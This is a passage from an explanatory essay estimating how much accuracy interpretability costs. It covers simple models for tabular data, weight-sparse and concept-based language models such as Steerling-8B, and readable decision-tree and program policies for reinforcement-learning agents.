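One result seems to conflict with the theory that noise narrows the gap. Billa and colleagues divided the datasets with numerical outcomes into three groups by the smoothness measure, which they also interpret as a measure of noise. The methods ranked much the same in all three groups, except that nearest-neighbour prediction did worse when the measure was high.

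However, the measure combines noise with two other things. If f is the true pattern, σ² is the noise variance, and x′ is the nearest neighbour of x, the average squared difference between the two outcomes is

$$2\sigma^2 + \text{average of } \big(f(x) - f(x')\big)^2$$

The second term is large if the pattern changes abruptly or the data are so sparse that even the nearest neighbour is far away. Suppose two datasets score 2. In the first, the noise variance is 1 and neighbours have the same true value, so a flexible model has little to gain. The second has no noise, but the true values of neighbours typically differ by 1.4, so a flexible model with enough data might gain a great deal. A group of datasets with high scores can contain both kinds.

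The comparison also used ranks. Noise shrinks the differences between scores but doesn't change their order on average, so similar rankings are compatible with the noise theory even if the measure captured only noise. A better test would estimate noise separately and check whether score differences shrink as noise rises.

### Comparisons that include opaque models

*PMLBmini* (Knauer, Grimm and Rodner, 2024) compared logistic regression with opaque models on 44 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and at most 500 rows each. The opaque models were two pre-trained neural networks and two automated systems that try many models and combine them. Logistic regression was at least as good as the best of the four on 16% of the datasets. It came within 1% of the best AUC on 34% of them, within 2% on 48%, and within 3% on 55%.

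On the other 45% of datasets, then, logistic regression did more than 3% worse than the best of four opaque models, although picking the best of four on such small samples favours models that scored well by chance. The automated systems tended to help on more complex datasets. The neural networks helped when the features had certain distributions, possibly those resembling the tables used to train them. Knauer and colleagues examined 3,932 measures of each dataset, and with only 44 datasets, some will correlate with the results by chance.

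Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, guarded against such coincidences by correcting for the number of measures they tried on the 51 datasets in TabArena. No measure reliably explained when neural networks beat trees. One was associated with the lead of foundation models over other models, but using it to predict the winner on a dataset left out of the analysis worked only about as well as always naming the family that won more often.

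Herre and colleagues acknowledge that 51 datasets may be too few to reveal a pattern. They also compare mostly opaque model families, so their results are weak evidence of how much accuracy interpretable models lose. These studies don't provide a formula for reliably estimating the gap from a description of a table.

### When different algorithms score alike

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, propose running several standard algorithms and comparing their scores. If very different algorithms do about equally well on both training and test data, the Rashomon set is probably large, and by the packing argument a large set is likely to contain a simple model. These algorithms run quickly, so an analyst can use them to decide whether a slower search for a simple model is worthwhile.

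They tested the idea on 38 datasets with logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. To estimate the size of each Rashomon set, they generated 250,000 trees of depth seven in each round of testing. The splits were random, but the training data determined the prediction in each leaf. A tree counted as good if its training accuracy was within five points of the best accuracy any of the five algorithms achieved.

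Semenova and colleagues report the results as fractions of all possible trees, such as 10<sup>−37</sup>%. Dividing each fraction by 2<sup>−128</sup>, the weight they gave each sampled tree, yields the share of sampled trees that were good.

| Dataset | Sampled trees that were good | Did the five algorithms score alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Card | 100% | Yes |
| Voting | 75% | Yes |
| HTRU_2 | 59% | Yes |
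| Mammographic Masses | 47% | Yes |
| Banknote | 0.03% | Yes |
| MNIST 4-9 (handwritten digits) | under 0.0004% | Yes |
| Monks-2 | under 0.0004% | No |
| Eye State | under 0.0004% | No |

Across 38 datasets, whenever the Rashomon set was large, the algorithms' accuracies were within about five points of one another, and the simpler algorithms were about as accurate as the complex ones. Noise was not the only cause of large sets, since Voting and HTRU_2 had large sets but little noise.

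Unfortunately, using the test means inferring in the opposite direction, from similar scores to a large set, and Banknote and MNIST 4-9 show that this inference can fail. On the digits, even a logistic regression that matches the other algorithms uses 784 pixels, so its accuracy doesn't imply that a readable model exists. A small estimated share of good models can also reflect how the table is laid out. In experiments on breast cancer data, adding useless columns lowered the estimate, and duplicating useful columns raised it.

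A five-point margin is also wide, because additive models are typically at most two points less accurate than opaque ones on tabular data. When one outcome is rare, even a model that always predicts the common outcome can fall within that margin, so the analyst should compare AUCs instead.

Finally, the algorithms may all score similarly low because the data lack useful information, or because the outcome depends on a combination of features that none of them found. Similar scores are stronger evidence for a simple model when the analyst also knows how much accuracy is possible.

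### Estimating the ceiling and climbing a ladder

Repeated cases provide an estimate of that limit. If two cases have identical inputs but different outcomes, no model using those inputs can predict both correctly. For numerical outcomes, the noise variance is half the average squared difference within such pairs. For yes-or-no outcomes, if a share D of the pairs disagree, the lowest possible error rate is between

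$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2D}}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad D$$

If 32% of pairs disagree, even the best possible model would be wrong between 20% and 32% of the time. Its error rate would be 20% if every case is equally noisy, and 32% if some outcomes are certain and the rest are equally likely to go either way.

The analyst can then fit a ladder of models, each able to express more than the last, on increasing amounts of data. Suppose a courier company wants to predict delivery times from distance, hour, district, vehicle and parcel weight. It has 8,000 past deliveries for training, and delivery times have a variance of 400 (a typical deviation of 20 minutes). Among 800 pairs of deliveries with the same recorded details, the average squared difference is also 400. The noise variance is therefore about 200, and the highest possible R-squared is about 1 − 200/400 = 0.50. With invented but plausible scores,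 the ladder might look like this:

| Model | R-squared, 2,000 rows | 4,000 rows | 8,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Additive | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Additive with five pairs | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Boosted trees | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Most of what the models cannot predict is noise. Replacing straight lines with curves adds 0.09, perhaps because traffic peaks twice a day. Five pairwise interactions add another 0.04, perhaps because rush hour matters more in the centre. Boosted trees add only 0.01 beyond that, so the company would lose almost no accuracy by choosing the readable model with five pairs.

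The learning curves show that boosted trees were behind at 2,000 rows and still improving at 8,000, so their lead may grow with more data. Based on the estimated ceiling, however, no model using the same columns could beat the five-pair model by more than about 0.06, or about 0.11 after allowing for sampling error in that estimate.

Other results would point to other causes:

- If all four models scored about 0.45, noise would leave little room for a gap.
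- If boosted trees scored 0.49 and had stopped improving, the five-pair model would probably be missing larger interactions or many small ones.
- If the ceiling were 0.90 and every model scored about 0.45, even the opaque model would have missed most of the pattern, and agreement between the models would be misleading. More data, better features or a tabular foundation model might then open a large gap.

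Comparing only a linear model with a boosted one can mislead. *TabReliBench* (2026) includes among its dataset measures the score of 50 small boosted trees divided by the score of a linear model. If that boosted model also scored 0.45, the courier's ratio would be about 1.45. This would suggest that interpretable models lose a lot of accuracy on the task, although the readable model with five pairs closes nearly all of the gap.

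The ceiling is the least certain part of the procedure. Tables with many continuous columns rarely contain exact repeats, so noise has to be estimated from near-identical cases. This overestimates the noise, because part of the difference in their outcomes comes from the difference in their inputs. Comparing closer pairs reduces this error. Accidental copies of the same record make the noise look smaller, since their outcomes always agree. The ceiling also applies only to the existing columns, so adding a column, such as weather, could raise it.

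### What a search for a simple model costs

Linear and additive models are usually quick to fit, but finding the best small tree can be slow because even 20 yes-or-no features allow about 8.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> trees of depth four. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which greedy trees were on average one to two percentage points less accurate than optimal ones, and up to ten points less on some datasets.

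Billa and colleagues found that GOSDT, a program that searches for optimal trees, took about 100 times as long as a greedy method. Its trees were smaller but slightly less accurate. The lower accuracy is compatible with the earlier studies, because GOSDT penalises leaves and can therefore choose a smaller tree over a more accurate one.

Newer programs are much faster. One by Babbar and colleagues searches thoroughly near the top of the tree, where a poor choice does the most damage, and uses the greedy method further down. On bicycle-rental data, it took about 10 seconds to produce results similar to those GOSDT produced in about 1,000 seconds.

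Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, present a program called PRAXIS that finds nearly all the good trees much faster than earlier methods, so that a user can choose among them. It quickly estimates how well each partial tree could turn out and discards the unpromising ones. For trees of up to five levels, it took 0.09 seconds on the COMPAS rearrest data, where earlier programs took 7 to 65 seconds. On a dataset about customers leaving a company, it took 35 seconds, while an exact method took more than 34 hours. It recovered at least 98% of the good trees on average wherever Heile and colleagues could check. Some tables still require a lot of time and memory, and one with 3,140 rows and 451 yes-or-no features took about 50 minutes and 29 gigabytes.

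At these speeds, an analyst can often search for a good small tree directly instead of first predicting whether one exists. But a faster search reduces only the part of the gap caused by poor searching. PRAXIS took 40 minutes on the 11 million rows of the Higgs data, where every earlier program ran out of time or memory. Even the best five-level tree would probably still be far less accurate on that data than a neural network.

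## What does interpretability cost in language models?

A courier company can replace its boosted trees with an additive model and read every curve, but nobody can do the same with a language model, which may have billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how these networks learn but not what they learn. Researchers therefore ask how much worse or more expensive a language model becomes if they build it so that only part of it is readable, such as its connections or its final step.

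In recent work, OpenAI researchers trying to make individual connections readable needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. By contrast, Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, expressed only its model's final step in concepts and reports a small loss in performance that does not grow with scale.

### Converting loss into computation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigns 86% probability to the correct token has a loss of about 0.15.

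Loss falls slowly as developers spend more computation on training. For ordinary models it roughly follows

$$L = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where C is the amount of training computation, and a and α are constants fitted to the results. For a standard design trained on web text, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the Guide Labs paper, estimate α at 0.060, so ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 13%. Now suppose an interpretable model's loss is higher by a fraction r than that of an ordinary model with the same computation. The ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 1/k of the computation, where

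$$k = (1+r)^{1/\alpha}$$

| Loss higher by | Equivalent factor in training computation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 2.3 |
| 15% | about 10 |
| 32% | about 100 |
| 51% | about 1,000 |

A 5% higher loss is equivalent to wasting more than half of the training budget. The larger factors are only a rough guide, because the estimate of α comes from fairly small models and would differ for other kinds of text.

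### Setting almost all the weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then connected to only a few other parts of the network, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

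To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one task, the model must close a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15. They used a second training process to select which parts of the network to keep, with a penalty for each part kept. Every discarded part was frozen at its average activity so that it could no longer respond to the text. At the same overall loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, "dense" model. When the researchers removed the circuit and kept everything else, the model performed much worse on the task, so the circuit was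 necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One early signal marks any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

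Reading a circuit can also reveal mistakes that nobody has seen yet. One model determined how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, so the model would close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete sparse model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is stronger evidence than circuit size alone because it concerned behaviour outside the original task.

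These successes cover a small part of what even a small model does. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and studied each by hand for about a day. Their pruning test is also fairly lenient. It freezes each discarded part's activity at the average, whereas a stricter test would replace that activity with values from unrelated text. In early experiments, they found the stricter test much harder to pass, and they accept that their circuits are not fully faithful by that standard.

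### Why zeros are expensive

Among models of the same total size, setting more weights to zero produced smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduced both circuit size and loss. A developer can therefore recover some of the lost performance with a larger model, but this takes more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability.

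The chips that train language models can't skip a sparse model's zero weights at full speed, because they get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers and the model's nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, the specialised block-multiplying units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. A developer can either use the fast units and multiply mostly by zero, or skip the zeros on the slow ones.

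Based on those speeds alone, skipping the zeros should be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%. Fetching scattered numbers from memory probably explains much of the difference, since the chip also moves data most efficiently in blocks. The fast units can skip zeros when every group of four weights contains at least two, but this at most doubles their speed.

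Training requires additional compute and memory. The program calculates updates for every weight, because a weight that is currently zero might become one of the largest after the next update. The standard training algorithm also stores running averages for every weight, and the early stages of training use a dense network anyway.

Better software could reduce some of this waste. Many neurons also die during training and contribute nothing, which the researchers hope to fix. But they argue that some of the inefficiency is permanent. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to carry each weight to the right arithmetic unit, taking up space that a dense design could use for calculation. They had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model (one of the most capable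 of its time) this way. In future work, they aim to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

Another option is to keep an existing dense model and train a sparse one to imitate it. Gao and colleagues connected the two at every layer with "bridges", small learned functions that translate activity in one model into activity in the other. In one test, they made the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark more like its signal for a single one, then translated the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Like other explanations added afterwards, the sparse model doesn't reduce the dense model's accuracy, but it may not match how the dense model works. The tests used models with only four layers.

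### Do the surviving connections mean anything?

A circuit with nine connections is short enough to read, but each connection may not have a clear purpose across all the text the model handles. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights by setting one to zero and finding where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. They then asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

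They then checked the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight, and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on ten fresh samples.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python code) | 15% |
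| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design, same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories are the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity, which raised the share of weights that passed the test about sixfold. Even so, at least 85% of the surviving weights in both sparse models failed. Many of these have little effect on the output, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. Some of the other weights that failed may have a clear purpose that the rules could not express, because most rules covered only one token or its neighbours. They could not describe, for example, a weight that matters whenever the text refers to a person.

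The exact percentages depend on the method. Using a different language model to write the rules changed a simpler version of the pass rate by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not everything it does. In one neuron that responds to numbers, separate weights mattered for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, but this does not explain what the model does with the numbers afterwards.

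### Expressing the last step in concepts

Madsen and colleagues left most of the network as it was. Their concept module sits just before the last layer, where an ordinary transformer has summarised everything it has worked out at a given position in a long list of numbers, h. The module splits this list into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The known part, k̂, is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". The unknown part, û, is a similar sum over about 101,000 concepts that the model found for itself and that have no human labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The last layer then gives each possible token a score:

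$$\text{score} = K + U + R$$

where K, U and R are the contributions of the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual. The layer calculates each contribution by multiplying that part of h by its list of weights for the token. The score is an exact sum, so a user can see how much each concept added. Suppose the token "journal" has a score of 5.0. A user might find that publishing and other named concepts contributed 2.0, unnamed concepts 2.5, and the residual 0.5. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

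No list of concepts this large existed, so the company built one automatically. A language model tagged millions of documents, and the team's software merged the tags into concepts and trained a smaller model to label more than a trillion tokens of text. To check the result, the team showed people the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that they did not. People later rated the automatic names somewhat higher than names written by other people. The concepts are therefore often meaningful, but users cannot assume that every name is accurate.

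The module resembles the concept bottlenecks used for photographs, except that its three parts always add up to h, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. A trained model's last layer therefore receives the same information as it would without the module. Any loss in performance must come from the module's effect on training, where the team rewarded the model for detecting the right concepts and randomly suppressed some of the residual so that the model would rely on it less.

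### Does the penalty grow with scale?

To measure how much the module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model, each with and without it. One was the standard design, which predicts the next token. The other was a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and can work on a whole block of text at once.

They conclude that the module causes "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". The offset is in the rate at which loss falls, and if anything, the models with the module improved faster. Ten times the computation reduced the loss by 15% with the module and 13% without it for the standard design, and by 15% with it and 11% without it for diffusion models.

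That advantage is unlikely to last. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that models with the module would eventually reach a lower loss than those without it, but the uncertainty is large enough that this may be a chance result. A more plausible explanation, from Madsen and colleagues, is that the module hurts small models most. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so doubling the network's width doubles the module's size while roughly quadrupling the rest. The module accounts for about 89% of all parameters when the rest of the network has 10 million, but only about 4% when it has 8 billion. This effect shrinks as models grow, which makes their improvement look steeper than it would be at larger scales.

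The experiment also covers a narrower range than the paper's summary suggests. The summary refers to three orders of magnitude of computation, a factor of a thousand, but the listed budgets run from 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, a factor of about 50. The team trained models both with and without the module over an even smaller range, a factor of about ten. Within that range there is no sign of a growing penalty, but frontier models use far more computation, and this experiment would not detect a penalty that appears only at that scale.

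The company then trained a much larger diffusion model with the module, Steerling-8B, using 7.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The team had predicted a loss of 2.61 from the small models, and the actual loss was 2.72. This prediction was fairly good for such a large extrapolation, but both figures are for models with the module, so comparing them does not measure how much interpretability worsens the loss. The error of 0.11 is equivalent to roughly a twofold difference in computation, which could hide a moderate penalty.

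### Steerling-8B and its peers

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which other developers had trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table shows average percentage scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
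| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scores about six points below the six base models' average of 57.8, a relative gap of roughly 10%, and almost 16 points below the best of them. The gap is larger among the instruction-following models, where Steerling-8B is 12 points, or 26%, below the average of 45.4. All of these are small open models, so the gap to the best available language model is wider.

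Only part of this shortfall is due to interpretability, and the comparison cannot show how much. The other models were trained with more computation, which should account for some of their lead. Madsen and colleagues also made mistakes that had little to do with the concept module. They hid too much of the text late in training, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Their training data also contained little mathematics and code. A further round of training repaired much of the damage, raising the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 14% to 44%, but a better first run might have led to higher scores.

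LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling-8B because it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. It scored ten points higher as a base model, but it was trained with more computation and on different data. Directly measuring how interpretability affects accuracy would require a second 8-billion-parameter model with the same data and training but no concept module.

### How much goes through the unreadable part?

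The module makes a prediction readable only to the extent that the prediction depends on named concepts. Madsen and colleagues calculate a "concept contribution" from K, U and R, the three parts of a token's score:

$$\frac{|K| + |U|}{|K| + |U| + |R|}$$

The average was 0.876 for the base version of Steerling-8B and 0.893 after instruction training, so by this measure 11% to 12% of the output came from the residual.

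The formula adds named and unnamed concepts together, so a person cannot necessarily read the other 88%. With a residual contribution of 1, the result is 0.875 whether named concepts contribute 6 to a token's score and unnamed ones 1, or the reverse, but a user would understand far less of the prediction in the second case. The formula also does not account for contributions that cancel. If named concepts contribute +3, unnamed ones −3 and the residual +1, the concept contribution is 0.86, although the final score of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

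The named concepts do have some influence on the model's output. When the researchers strengthened a concept's direction inside an early version of Steerling-8B, an automatic judge's rating of how strongly the concept appeared in the text rose from 0.03 to 1.07 out of 2, while its fluency rating fell from 1.11 to 0.97. Named and unnamed concepts also overlap, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributes, and the measured overlap increased after instruction training.

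The clearest evidence that interpretability reduces accuracy comes from removing the residual. Madsen and colleagues did this in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, forcing everything through the named and unnamed concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, was about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing among the four endings would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Its loss on ordinary text was also clearly higher throughout training. The team considered the drop in performance too large and kept the residual.

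Removing the unnamed concepts as well would probably reduce accuracy much more, because the named ones mostly describe a passage's topic. Knowing that a sentence is about publishing helps little in predicting whether its next word is "the" or "a". Named concepts can also carry information beyond their names, as they do in bottlenecks for photographs. To limit this, the team often replaced the model's concept scores with the correct labels early in training, but phased this out later because no labels are available once the model is in use.

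### Two different demands

The large difference in cost between the two projects is mostly a difference in what they made readable.

| | Weight-sparse transformers | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What a person can follow | The connections in small circuits | How concepts add up to a token's score |
| What stays opaque | Most behaviour outside the tasks studied | How the network gets from text to concepts, the unnamed concepts, and the residual |
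| Size reached | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 8 billion parameters |
| Reported cost | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | About 10% below the average score of base models with 2 to 16 times the computation |

Suppose a programmer wants to know why a model closed a string with the wrong quotation mark. In a sparse model, they could trace the signal from the opening mark to the prediction and find where it failed. Steerling-8B might show that a concept related to Python strings raised the score of the wrong mark, but not how its billions of ordinary weights activated that concept. But Steerling-8B gives a breakdown for every token it writes, while finding and reading a sparse circuit takes a separate search and a good deal of human work.

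Language models, like image models, lose little accuracy when only the last layer has to be readable, and they lose more as designers require more readability. Neither project shows that a fully readable language model is possible, however much accuracy is given up. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Other designs involve similar compromises. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a separate research group, classifies many models with side channels like the residual as trading some faithfulness for better performance. One design, the Backpack, stores several fixed "senses" for each word and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. Gao, Meng and colleagues suspect that this additive model may struggle when senses interact in more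 complicated ways. An ordinary opaque network chooses the weights, so a reader can see which senses mattered but not why.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks go further and replace each connection with a curve that an analyst can plot, much as an additive model does for each feature. According to the same survey, in earlier tests they were slow and unstable to train, and performed worse than standard networks as the model or the number of inputs grew. The survey describes these drawbacks in words but doesn't measure them on a common scale, and it says researchers have tested most such designs only on small or medium-sized models.

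## How much performance do agents give up to be readable?

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting and observing the results. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action. Readable policies are harder to evaluate than readable predictions because every action changes the situations the agent faces later.

Most of the evidence comes from games and simulated machines. On simple control problems, decision trees score about as well as deep networks, but on two simulated robots they score about half as much. Python programs written by language models have beaten deep networks on some games. When an agent writes out its reasoning in words, the main drawback is the extra computation.

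### Fitting a tree to a network's decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, such as points in a game. This method works well for neural networks but is hard to use with decision trees, so researchers usually train a network first and then fit a tree that imitates it.

The simplest way to turn a network into a decision tree is to record what the network does in each situation it encounters and fit the tree to the resulting table. In the cart-pole problem, for example, a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. A good network keeps the pole nearly upright, so the table contains few cases of a badly leaning pole. If the tree makes a small mistake and the pole starts to lean, its errors can build up because it was fitted to few examples of how to recover.

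A method called DAgger corrects this. The tree takes control, and the network labels every situation the tree reaches with the action the network would have taken. The researchers add these cases to the table, fit a new tree and repeat. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) found that DAgger produced better policies than simple copying on both classic control problems and simulated robots.

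Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added weights to this procedure and called the result VIPER. It samples each situation s in proportion to

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here V(s) is the total future reward if the network keeps control, and Q(s, a) is the total if the agent takes action a now and the network then takes over. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action. In the video game Pong, a wrong move might lose 0.01 points on average while the ball is far away, but a whole point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. VIPER would then sample the second situation 100 times as often, so more of the tree's limited number of questions go to situations where a mistake loses the most reward.

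On Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves) matched the network's perfect score of 21. A tree with 127 nodes, about a sixth as many, scored 20. Without the weights, a perfect score took 7,967 nodes. On cart-pole, a tree with a single question and two possible answers got a perfect score.

Bastani and colleagues also fitted a tree to a network that controlled the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. The tree's reward was 4,014, 4% below the network's 4,189. But the tree had 9,757 nodes, so the result doesn't show that a readable tree would do as well.

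Small trees can also be checked and repaired. For a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues used a program to search for starting positions from which a 31-node tree would lose. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. They added one question to the top of the tree, and the program then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

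These imitation results may understate what readable policies can do. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that imitation works badly when no tree can approximate the network well. In that case, a tree with a different strategy might still succeed.

### Scores on ten control problems

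In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to ten trained networks. The table gives the average reward of each and the number of values that describe the situation, taken from Kohler and colleagues' list of the same tasks. Higher rewards are better, even on tasks where all the rewards are negative.

| Task | Values describing the situation | Network | Tree |
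|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | −101 | −102 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | 2 | 94 | 94 |
| Pendulum | 3 | −174 | −207 |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | 6 | −84 | −86 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander (continuous) | 8 | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree fell far behind the network only on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where it earned 44% and 54% less reward. On LunarLander it did much better than the network, probably because the network was poorly trained.

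Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit of 1,024 leaves caused the two large gaps. Each leaf of an ordinary tree holds one fixed action, so a tree needs many leaves to approximate the smoothly changing forces that HalfCheetah and Walker2d each require at six joints. Swimmer also needs smoothly changing forces, but only at two joints, and it had no gap. Lack of data is unlikely to explain the large gaps, because the network can label as many simulated situations as the researchers want.

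The size of the gap also depends on the network being copied. Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree lost only 4%, but their network scored less than half as much as Ringer and Tokic's. A less skilful policy may be easier to copy, although the two studies may also have used different versions of the task.

Kohler and colleagues ran the largest comparison, fitting about 40,000 policies to trained networks. These included linear models, trees of various sizes and very small neural networks. The policies almost always matched the original network on classic control problems such as cart-pole, but on average they did not match it on simulated robots or Atari video games. That average includes trees with only a handful of nodes, so we can learn little from it about how well the best readable policy did.

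Some fairly readable policies solved Pong and HalfCheetah, but none solved Seaquest, an Atari game in which 180 values describe the situation. The standard for "solved" is lenient, though, because Kohler and colleagues set the HalfCheetah threshold at a reward of 3,000. Ringer and Tokic's tree would count as solving HalfCheetah despite earning 44% less reward than the network.

Kohler and colleagues also examined which properties of a task predict how readable its good policies are. They rewrote each policy as plain Python and measured its length and how long it took to choose an action. The number of values describing the situation was the most important property for both measures. Because the analysis covers only readability, it can't predict how much reward a readable policy would lose on a new task. For example, Pong has 20 such values, more than HalfCheetah, yet a tree can play it perfectly.

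The type of policy that best combined reward and readability also varied by task, with a tree doing best on Pong and a small neural network on LunarLander. An analyst who tried only trees could therefore overestimate how much reward is lost by using a compact policy, although a small network is readable only under a loose definition.

### How small can the tree be?

A tree with 1,024 leaves is too large for most people to read, so Ringer and Tokic also measured how much the reward fell as they pruned the trees. Their most successful method runs the tree, counts how often it visits each node and removes the least-visited ones. If the reward falls too far, the method restores them and removes fewer. This check is needed because a rarely visited node may handle an emergency.

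On the continuous version of LunarLander, the full tree earned 90% of the network's reward. With 126 leaves it earned 62%, but with 32 leaves it earned 78%. Reward varied greatly between landings, so the increase from 62% to 78% may be chance, and so may some of the 32-leaf tree's result. Still, the 32-leaf tree averaged 206, above the 200 that counts as solving the task. On cart-pole, the method reduced the tree to six leaves without losing any reward.

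On most tasks, reward fell slowly as the tree shrank, then sharply once the tree became too small. The 1,024-leaf trees can therefore score much higher than smaller ones, so a user who needs a tree of a particular size should measure reward at that size.

Another limitation of most of the Atari results is that the readable policies received lists of objects, with positions and sometimes speeds, instead of the pixels on the screen. These lists are much like the meaningful columns of a table. The experiments therefore measure how much performance agents lose by making their decisions readable once another program has interpreted the image.

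### Programs written by language models

A language model can directly write a policy as a readable program. The program then makes every decision without calling the model again, so a person can read how the agent decides even though nobody can follow how the model came up with the program.

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) had already used programs as policies in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, where they searched for programs that imitated a network driving a simulated racing car. The programs drove more smoothly than the network and transferred better to new tracks, but they had to be written in a specially designed programming language. Language models can write programs in ordinary Python and revise them after seeing how they fail.

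Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) tested this on six Atari games in *Code to Control*. A language model wrote a program to play, then revised it after each game using the score and a record of play. After 20 games, the researchers kept the best program.

One early Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and often arrived too late. The model changed the target to

$$\text{predicted height} = \text{ball height} + 5 \times \text{change in height per step}$$

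It also made the paddle follow the target more closely. In the next game, the score rose from −8 to +18. A reader can see what changed and why it should help.

The programs beat a deep network on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, and lost to it on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The network trained for 20 million steps, while the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps of play on most games. But Ahmed and colleagues report the best single game in each run, which probably overstates how well a program usually plays. Revisions often made programs worse, and 72% of all game scores were below the best earlier score in the same run.

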